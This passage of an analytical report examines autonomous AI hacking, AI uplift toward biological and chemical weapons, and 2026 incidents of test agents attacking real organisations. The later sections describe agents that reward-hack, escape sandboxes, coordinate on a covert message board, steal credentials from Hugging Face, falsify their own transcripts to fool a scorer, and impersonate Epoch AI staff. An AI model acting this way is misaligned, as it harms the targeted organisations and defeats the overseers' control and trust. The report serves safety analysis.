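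The agents had instructions to say when they were stuck, analyse the reasons and propose a new strategy, but evidently telling a model to recover from mistakes does not give it the ability to do so.

Stronger models have since overcome much of this weakness. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step attack in April 2026. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's own test results, reports that it also solved all 35 of the CyBench puzzles Anthropic ran, whereas the best model of July 2025 had solved a quarter of the full set. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats CyBench as essentially saturated and collects results from harder tests. One of them, CyScenarioBench, requires an agent to complete an attack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro never succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6 per cent of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2 per cent, and its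 successor Mythos 5, released in June, in 36.7 per cent.

The failures of early 2026 were therefore due to the limits of particular models, not of language models in general. Long attacks became possible as models got better at long tasks, which fits the view that such attacks need planning. But the models improved in many other ways over the same months, so the timing alone doesn't show that better planning made the difference.

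### How Mythos Preview became good at hacking

Mythos Preview would be weak evidence that skill at cyberattacks is linked to general competence if its developer had trained it specifically on attacks. Some accounts give the impression that this happened. T3-CIDERS (2026), a site hosted by Old Dominion University, described the model as "honed to excel in cybersecurity red-team tasks", meaning simulated attacks.

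Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" to have these capabilities. The improvement was abrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

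Much of this advance came from combining steps. A single flaw often gives an attacker only a limited power, such as reading one piece of memory, and a useful exploit may need several of these powers in the right order. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability both to create these powers and to combine them into complete attacks. People without the relevant expertise could benefit too. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

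The explanation still depends on Anthropic's own account. Even if Anthropic did not "explicitly" train for the skill, related training may have contributed, because a model that learns to debug programs learns much of what it needs to find security flaws. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of cyber tests, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That jump alone does not show whether targeted training or general progress caused it.

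Another developer's experience gives Anthropic's account some support. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developer kept collections of exploits, malware source code and other operational attack material out of the training data, and trained the model to refuse such work. The developer still rated Beam's autonomous attacking ability as "competent but clearly bounded", and expected a stronger harness to raise the scores. Beam therefore had some attacking skill without being trained on that material, but nobody has published results for a version trained with it, so it is unclear how much difference it would have made.

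### Worms and plans made in advance

Programs with no general competence attacked computers without human guidance long before language models existed. One kind, the worm, copies itself from one machine to another. The Morris worm of 1988 spread by exploiting flaws in common network software and guessing passwords. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a flaw in Windows and locked people's files.

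Automated attack programs later became more sophisticated. Anthropic recalls the first Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, an American military research agency, held ten years before Mythos Preview. Machines in that contest found, exploited and repaired flaws in specially written software without human help.

A worm needs no judgement of its own because its author made the decisions in advance. The argument therefore rests on the false assumption that an AI must do the planning whenever no human guides the attack. Whether the AI must plan depends on how much of the attack the author can foresee.

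Suppose that at each step of an attack, a fixed program has a 5 per cent chance of meeting a situation it can't handle, which ends the attack. It will complete a five-step attack 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), but a 32-step attack only 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). An agent that can recover from half of these situations fails at 2.5 per cent of steps, and completes the 32-step attack 44 per cent of the time (0.975³²). These figures are invented and the calculation assumes the steps are independent, but it shows why recovering from surprises matters more as an attack gets longer.

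A worm avoids the problem by trying a short plan on every machine it can reach. That does not work for an intruder who wants one company's files, because the right plan depends on which machines the company has and which passwords open them. Nobody outside the company knows this until the attack is under way.

### How much a harness can supply

An attacker can also give a model part of the plan and let it work out the rest. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a harness for attacking networks of several machines. Models using it choose among five high-level tasks, which the harness translates into detailed commands. The harness also tracks the network and possible routes through it.

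Small models with this harness succeeded in 9 of 10 test networks, while larger models with an expert's prompt and a command line succeeded in 2. When the researchers removed the five tasks, none of the ten models tested succeeded in any network. For these models, most of them now old, a good harness helped more than a better model. But the small models still had to decide what to do next, so *Incalmo* shows only that a harness can reduce the competence an attack requires, without eliminating the need for it.

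Fort, chief scientist at the security company AISLE, goes further in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, arguing that the decisive advantage lies in the system rather than the model. He tested eight small, cheap models on the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

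That test was much easier than Anthropic's. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models were given detailed context, such as which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Working that out is a large part of the judgement at issue. AISLE then built a simple pipeline that scans an entire program without such directions. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the pipeline repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw using a very small model. It also found some new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE has a commercial interest in these results, but the confirmed bugs are a substantive answer to the objection.

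Dividing an attack into narrow tasks works mainly for finding flaws. The search of a program splits easily into thousands of similar jobs, each covering one piece of code. Anthropic's harness, for example, assigned a different file to each agent. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at this work, and that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in writing exploits. Moving through a network is harder to divide, because each discovery changes what the intruder should do next. Google's exploit_agent came closer to a fixed pipeline for a complete break-in, but it still relied on language models to work out each flaw. There is little evidence of what it achieved.

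Specialised models may replace general ones in some of these jobs. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites CyberPal 2.0, a family of small security models from IBM that matched or surpassed leading models on cybersecurity tests. AISLE emphasises a defensive task, matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to the right category of weakness. If that task resembles the knowledge tests in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a high score is fairly weak evidence of the ability to carry out an attack.

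Some evidence also suggests that a capable model gains little from written guidance. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports on a hacking agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without written procedures. The procedures made no detectable difference across 180 runs on 15 challenges. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the agent already succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time without the procedures. Written guidance is also only one part of a harness, and the choice of harness mattered a great deal in Lin and colleagues' contest.

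### AGI, general agentic competence or skill in one domain

Autonomous attack does not require general competence in the sense of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but Krakauer cites a proposal that it would match or exceed a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. Worms had no such abilities, and the agents that broke into about 100 websites in 2026 probably ran on an inexpensive model. Doubting that AGI is near is therefore no reason to dismiss autonomous attacks, and such attacks do not show that AGI is near.

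A weaker claim is that an autonomous attacker needs general agentic competence, meaning the ability to plan, keep track of a long task, and notice and recover from errors in any domain. For long intrusions into unfamiliar networks, the evidence supports this claim best. However, that evidence only shows how today's systems acquire the necessary skill, and other attackers might acquire it differently. A fixed program can be enough for short attacks on known flaws.

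A sceptic about AGI can accept this weaker claim, because agentic competence comes in degrees. A model may have enough to get through a company's network and still fall far short of a person in scientific judgement or common sense. But a sceptic who accepts the claim must also treat ordinary progress in coding and long office tasks as a source of cyber risk, even when a developer has left hacking out of the training. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who expects general progress to stall should expect progress on the longest attacks to stall too, except where better harnesses or cheaper computation compensate.

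It remains possible that an attacker needs planning and recovery only within hacking. Zhang and colleagues mention the superhuman Go programs of the 2010s, which planned far ahead in one game and could do nothing else. But hacking is a much wider domain than Go, which has fixed rules and a fully visible board. An intruder may have to read technical manuals, understand a company's emails and judge which documents are valuable. A system that could do all this would already be fairly general. None of the attacks of 2025 and 2026 is known to have used a model trained only for hacking.

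If someone built an AI system that could carry out attacks autonomously but lacked general competence, a person could deny that AI has any general intelligence and still expect autonomous attacks. Such a system would be harder to anticipate, because scores on general tests might not show that it was coming. Restrictions on the leading general-purpose models would not affect it.

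## Does the change extend to biological and chemical weapons?

A computer intrusion happens entirely on computers, so an agent with a command line can in principle do all of it. Making a biological or chemical weapon also requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Agents can now do much of the research before the laboratory work, but the laboratory work itself still depends on people.

In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an agent had independently started a biological weapons project, obtained biological materials or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen. The available evidence comes from trials with human novices, agents directing harmless experiments and developers' assessments of their own models.

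### Why the physical work matters so much

The chance that a biological or chemical attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each necessary step, as in an intrusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has a 20 per cent chance of getting the research and planning right, and a 5 per cent chance of then carrying out the laboratory work. Its overall chance is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. If agents made the research and planning perfect, the overall chance would rise to 5 per cent, the limit set by the laboratory work. That fivefold increase would be serious for a weapon that could kill thousands, but in an intrusion agents can improve the chance of success at every step.

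Repeated attempts also help less than they do in hacking. The hacker who sent agents against 1,200 websites paid about $4 for each one and could ignore the failures. A failed experiment uses up materials and often days of work, and buying more materials may attract attention. An agent inside a network can learn from an error message within seconds, but an agent that designs an experiment has to wait for the result.

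### The trial with 153 novices

The largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with the physical work ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants could repeat a task as often as they liked.

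The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five without AI (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result rules out little. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 76 per cent reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

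Their other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have provided no benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

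Lack of practical skill is one explanation for the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may give better advice, but the novice would still have to do the work by hand.

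Novices seem to gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They warn against comparing such figures across studies, because the studies measure different things. They also report a dispute over how much of a barrier practical skill is. One analysis argues that people overstate this barrier, and that current models can accurately guide a user through the recovery of a live virus. Nobody has yet published a trial showing that novices with 2026 models can follow such guidance successfully.

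Hong and colleagues measured uplift, so participants did all the physical work and decided what to ask the models. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and gave participants no tools for automating experiments. It therefore provides little evidence about what agents could do alone.

### Which stages can agents do?

Agents do best at work done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on three digital biology tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, a real robot ran scripts written by a model and produced the intended result. The agents were weaker where a task required new reasoning instead of published knowledge. OpenAI now also tests its models on longer projects, including an evaluation described in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*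 in which an agent has to plan and carry out a whole analysis of genetic data.

In chemistry, too, design can be much faster than production. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the objective of a drug-discovery model, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates. Someone would still have to make a candidate and test whether it was as toxic as predicted.

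| Stage | What agents can do | What still passes through people |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search and planning | Much of the work | Setting the goal and judging the plan |
| Design on a computer | Some tasks better than a typical expert | Deciding which designs are worth testing |
| Obtaining materials | No public case involving a weapon | Suppliers, who may check the customer and the order |
| Laboratory work | Direct robots through some routine procedures | Building, supplying and repairing the laboratory |
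| Data analysis | Much of the work | Interpreting some results and catching errors |
| Production and use of a weapon | No public case | All of it, as far as anyone knows |

The table's divisions are approximate, and success at separate stages does not show that an agent could connect them. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory confirmed that it worked.

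### Laboratories that agents can direct

An AI agent can't do physical lab work itself, but it can use a cloud laboratory, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* defines as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software, with robots carrying out the experiments and returning data. In principle, this removes the need for a person to do the physical work, but the published studies still involve a good deal of human work.

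Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a standard test protein more cheaply, a harmless and commercially useful goal. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Six rounds over six months tested nearly 30,000 different mixtures, by the paper's count, and cut the cost to $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the best published figure.

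According to the paper's abstract, human intervention was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading supplies, but the full text describes more. When repeated tests gave inconsistent results, staff changed some of the ingredients and checked them by hand. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round they improved two of the main biological ingredients, then gave the model internet access and a rival team's paper. Performance jumped in the next round, so some of the gain may be due to the staff. The record-low cost also comes from reactions in small tubes, which the paper describes people testing by hand.

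People also set limits on what GPT-5 could request. Software checked each design against a fixed format and a list of permitted ingredients before the robots would run it. This was meant to catch experiments that made no sense or that the equipment could not perform, but a laboratory could add a safety check at the same point.

A newer system needs less expertise from its user. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, helped when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. Turner points out that AutoDNA still relies on human expertise, even when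 the person making the request has none.

Chan and colleagues mention three other systems. BioMARS combines language models with a two-armed robot and grew cells about as well as people working by hand. ChemCrow and Coscientist, two older systems based on GPT-4, planned and ran chemical reactions on automated equipment. All of these are research projects in well-equipped institutions. They show that agents can direct routine procedures, but not that agents can set up a laboratory or rescue an unfamiliar experiment that has gone wrong.

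In October 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said that humans were still essential for oversight and implementation in cloud laboratories. It also expected partial automation to spread some of the specialised skills whose scarcity had kept people from making weapons. The studies of GPT-5 and AutoDNA are consistent with both judgements.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to describe CB-2 as helping moderately resourced teams that have expert support. Although Anthropic calls its new wording a clarification, the test is now whether a model could substitute for world-leading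 specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

In its public summary of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) as a precaution treats the model as having reached CB-1, but concludes that it does not reach CB-2. Anthropic writes about the similar Claude Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. The company now applies the same precaution to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October, so CB-1 no longer separates its most powerful models from the rest.

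For the second judgement, Anthropic relied on experts who tested what Opus 5.5 could contribute to a novel weapon. They found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made errors that users without expertise in the field missed. These are weaknesses of scientific judgement, and a later model could overcome them without any progress in robotics.

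Opus 5.5 may not be far below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold in June, but in *Claude Fable 5* it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such conclusions are also hard for outsiders to check. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic depends on tests run by people, and says it knows of no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

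Both thresholds describe a model helping people, not an agent attacking alone. CB-1 concerns how much a model helps a person, and CB-2 concerns whether it could replace some of the rarest expertise on a team that would still have its own people, equipment and purpose.

### Does the human-attacker assumption hold better here?

It does, mainly because people still supply so much of the labour. They also supplied the intent in the publicly known cases. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article, reports that Anthropic found five cases in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some of that work may have been legitimate, since laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. In India, police investigated an alleged plot whose members had consulted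 chatbots, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says in the same article that for organisations that already have laboratories and scientists, AI amplifies expertise without removing the need for it. A state weapons programme already employs people with the practical skills a novice lacks, so agents could speed up its research without hitting the physical bottleneck as soon. But the attacker would still be human, because people would choose the programme's purpose and targets.

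The assumption is weaker for anyone who can hire a laboratory. AutoDNA shows that someone can have an experiment done without knowing how to do it. The technicians who load the robots might not know what the work is for, just as Claude's instances in the 2025 espionage campaign were not told that they were part of an attack. Skilled people would still do some of the work, but they could refuse only if they recognised the danger.

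Suppliers and laboratories would at least have an opportunity to recognise an attempt to make such a weapon. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis, the step that turns a digital design into a physical molecule, a critical control point. Suppliers can check who the customer is and what the order contains, and the United States introduced new rules on such orders in 2026. Chan and colleagues also want agents connected to laboratory equipment to stop for human authorisation before any safety-critical action. A cloud laboratory's customers cannot remove its approval steps, whereas intruders can leave such steps out of the software they use to run their own agents.

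These checks work only if the request reaches someone who performs them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if agents can send their requests to unregulated, decentralised equipment. Chan and colleagues have a similar concern about benchtop synthesis machines, whose owners no longer need an outside supplier. They want manufacturers to build tamper-resistant screening into the machines.

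Robots that could prepare their own supplies, repair faults and handle a wider range of experiments would weaken the assumption further, because fewer people would see the work. Models that recover from failed experiments as well as they now recover from failed break-ins would also weaken it. An attacker with only one of these advances would still depend on skilled people, either to carry out the experiments or to work out why they failed.

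## What happened when agents attacked without being told to?

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on practice programs in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise they had until a week after the attack ended.

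This is the best-documented undirected attack so far, because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outside researchers read many of the agents' transcripts. Agents from other developers have also reached real organisations during tests. In some of those cases, the agent was probably trying to follow its instructions and hit a real system by mistake, so they are weaker evidence that agents will pick victims themselves.

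### First signs in May

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs two months before the attack, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually attacked Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, but the attack failed.

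Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into an improvised message board. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they didn't need to break into anything to use it. By 26 May, tips from the board had helped agents get onto the internet. That day other agents, which already had limited web access, found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository on the company's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, which happened six weeks later.

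Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been.

Training had also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack and found that when a tool was missing or broken, agents sometimes completed the task by probing the system around them. They were rewarded for finishing, and the probing became more common as training went on. This is an example of reward hacking, or getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

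### Missed warnings in June and July

The next warning came during ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

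The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic made Artifactory crash late on 4 July. This time the responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, blocked the flaws it knew about and withdrew the shared login, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although their staff had identified it more than a week earlier.

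OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of these early signals. Its repairs in July also left the main causes in place. The model behind most of the agents had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet were available, and many of the ExploitGym tasks still had no known solution. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) remain unsolved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

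### The break-in of 11 to 13 July

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. On 8 July some of them escaped onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the rebuilt Artifactory. That evening an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board.

OpenAI allowed Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, to investigate what happened next. Both organisations work on AI safety and are independent of OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three researchers estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan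 to release. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The board let agents divide up work. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

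Agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues to how ExploitGym was scored. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files, including credentials for the company's own systems. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that work together).

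OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, and about 700 of them, no more than 3.5 per cent, joined the attack. Most of the others never came across the board, so the low share does not show that they would have refused. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off, more than 90 per cent joined.

Some agents altered parts of their own transcripts, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators found signs of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined.

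The attack lost most of its force by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down before they had used up their budgets. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack.

### What the agents took

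Much of what the agents took was useful mainly for getting further into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging system. They also downloaded four private code repositories. On the last day, an agent changed some of Hugging Face's private source code and submitted the change for review, but it never became part of a released product.

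Customers were much less affected. According to Hugging Face's technical reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. They also read some records about search queries. The company found no tampering with the public models or datasets on its site, but an agent made some private data public by copying rows from a private dataset into an open one.

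OpenAI first announced that its models had breached Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explains that Hugging Face later found its network restrictions had kept the agents out of that database. The agents had reached a separate internal database, which held the five datasets.

The agents also stored stolen data and attack files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. They took over an application on the cloud service Modal and launched much of the attack from it. Hugging Face later corrected its account of this application. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had set it up under the CyberGym name, and ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved in OpenAI's test.

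It is unclear whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI writes that they completed their objectives, but Wijk and colleagues report that the break-in produced little that would have helped to trick the scorer.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly concluded that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model the agents used. It suggested that the attacker had either got round a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without restrictions. Both explanations assume that someone wanted to attack Hugging Face. Nobody had ordered the attack, but the more than 17,000 agent actions the company had recorded did not show this. A victim may therefore be unable to tell an undirected attack from a delegated one unless investigators find the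 operator's instructions, as they did on the exposed Cairn control panels.

Safeguards on commercial models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Its analysts asked these models to examine the attack records, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It learned what had happened only because agents were now attacking OpenAI as well. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI staff to another ExploitGym run, in which agents had taken control of parts of the company's research infrastructure and read 956 stored passwords and keys. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had regained access using material that the earlier agents had left behind.

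OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and had stopped all use and training of the main model by 25 July.

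### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment for the investigation. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded several subjects:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the break-in had gone
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs
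- the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure
- how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

The investigators also could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their account, but the investigators say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions.

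They also had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had lied to them. These problems affect their stories about particular agents more than their message counts, which they could check against the board's records. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings and the effects of training.

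### Mistaken targets and self-chosen targets

An agent told to attack a system in a hacking test can end up attacking a real organisation for two different reasons. It may have a mistaken target, which means it is trying to attack the test system but an error in the set-up leads it to a real one. It may also attack a self-chosen target, a system that nobody set as a target.

One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the attack would still have happened if the testers had set up the test as they intended. A test that accidentally uses a real company's web address would be harmless with the right address. The Hugging Face attack would still have happened, because the agents were told to exploit one particular flaw in one particular program, and following those instructions would never have led them to another company's servers. To prevent this kind of attack, a developer needs either barriers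 that agents cannot break through or agents that do not try to break through them.

Anthropic's cases look more like mistakes. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 produced is harder to classify. It ran on 15 systems after appearing on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Nobody can know in advance who will install a package from PyPI, so the agent was not attacking a specific target, although it may have mistaken PyPI for part of the test.

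OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as the first known case of its kind, meaning the first by a group of agents acting together without authorisation. In the April cases, agents had already attacked real organisations without anyone wanting them to.

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) includes a Meta agent among those that left a test environment and reached a real organisation. *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* (Tom's Hardware France) mentions that Google's Gemini had targeted companies in earlier security tests. Irregular ran both sets of tests. Both descriptions are too brief to show which kind of target was involved.

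Two further cases involve OpenAI's agents, one concerning the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the other concerning RubyGems, a public library of code in the Ruby language. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* lists Australian government websites and RubyGems among the incidents alleged in California's lawsuit of 16 November. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the agents probably chose these targets themselves, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to target them.

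### A new case in October

The clearest case disclosed since October also shows that mistaken and self-chosen targets are not always clearly distinct. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested how agents running Gemini 4 Argon behaved under a standing order never to stop or give up. It asked them to find the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI runs.

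About 40 agents began searching Epoch's website for administrator logins and test records. According to Tom's Hardware France, they sent 36,411 requests in three hours, or about five a minute for each agent. Epoch noticed the unusual activity and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. The agents sent 487 messages, and some posed as Epoch employees. After the two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site, several agents still tried to reach the real one.

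Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three such events in October and says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs says it never asked for intrusion or impersonation, but admits it should have gotten Epoch's permission first.

Trajectory Labs sent the agents to find answers that only Epoch could plausibly have had, so the task pointed them towards Epoch without naming it as a target. The agents themselves decided to attack, since they could have reported that they could not find the answers.

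The Trajectory Labs case also makes it harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on one unusual OpenAI model. Agents from a different developer, working on a mathematics task, also set up an unauthorised shared space and shared ways to get around the restrictions. In both cases, many agents faced impossible tasks and were strongly encouraged to keep trying, by their training at OpenAI and by their instructions at Trajectory Labs.

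| Case (2026) | What the agents were doing | Kind of target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, from April | Hacking tests with a faulty set-up | Probably mistaken | Break-ins at three organisations; a malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Hugging Face, July | A hacking test with many impossible tasks | Self-chosen | Theft of credentials and code; access to five customer datasets |
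| Meta and Google models | Security tests by Irregular | Unclear | Meta's agent reached a real organisation's systems; Gemini targeted companies |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI's testing | Probably self-chosen | Allegation not yet tested in court |
| RubyGems | OpenAI's testing | Probably self-chosen | Allegation not yet tested in court |
| Epoch AI, October | Looking for answers that did not exist | Self-chosen, but suggested by the task | Attempted break-in; no access to private data |

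### How many cases are there?

The table leaves out most of the incidents that developers know about. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Many of them may not have been successful attacks. Inc. Russia reports a further allegation that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents, some of which exposed employees' personal data. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says all large developers face such risks.

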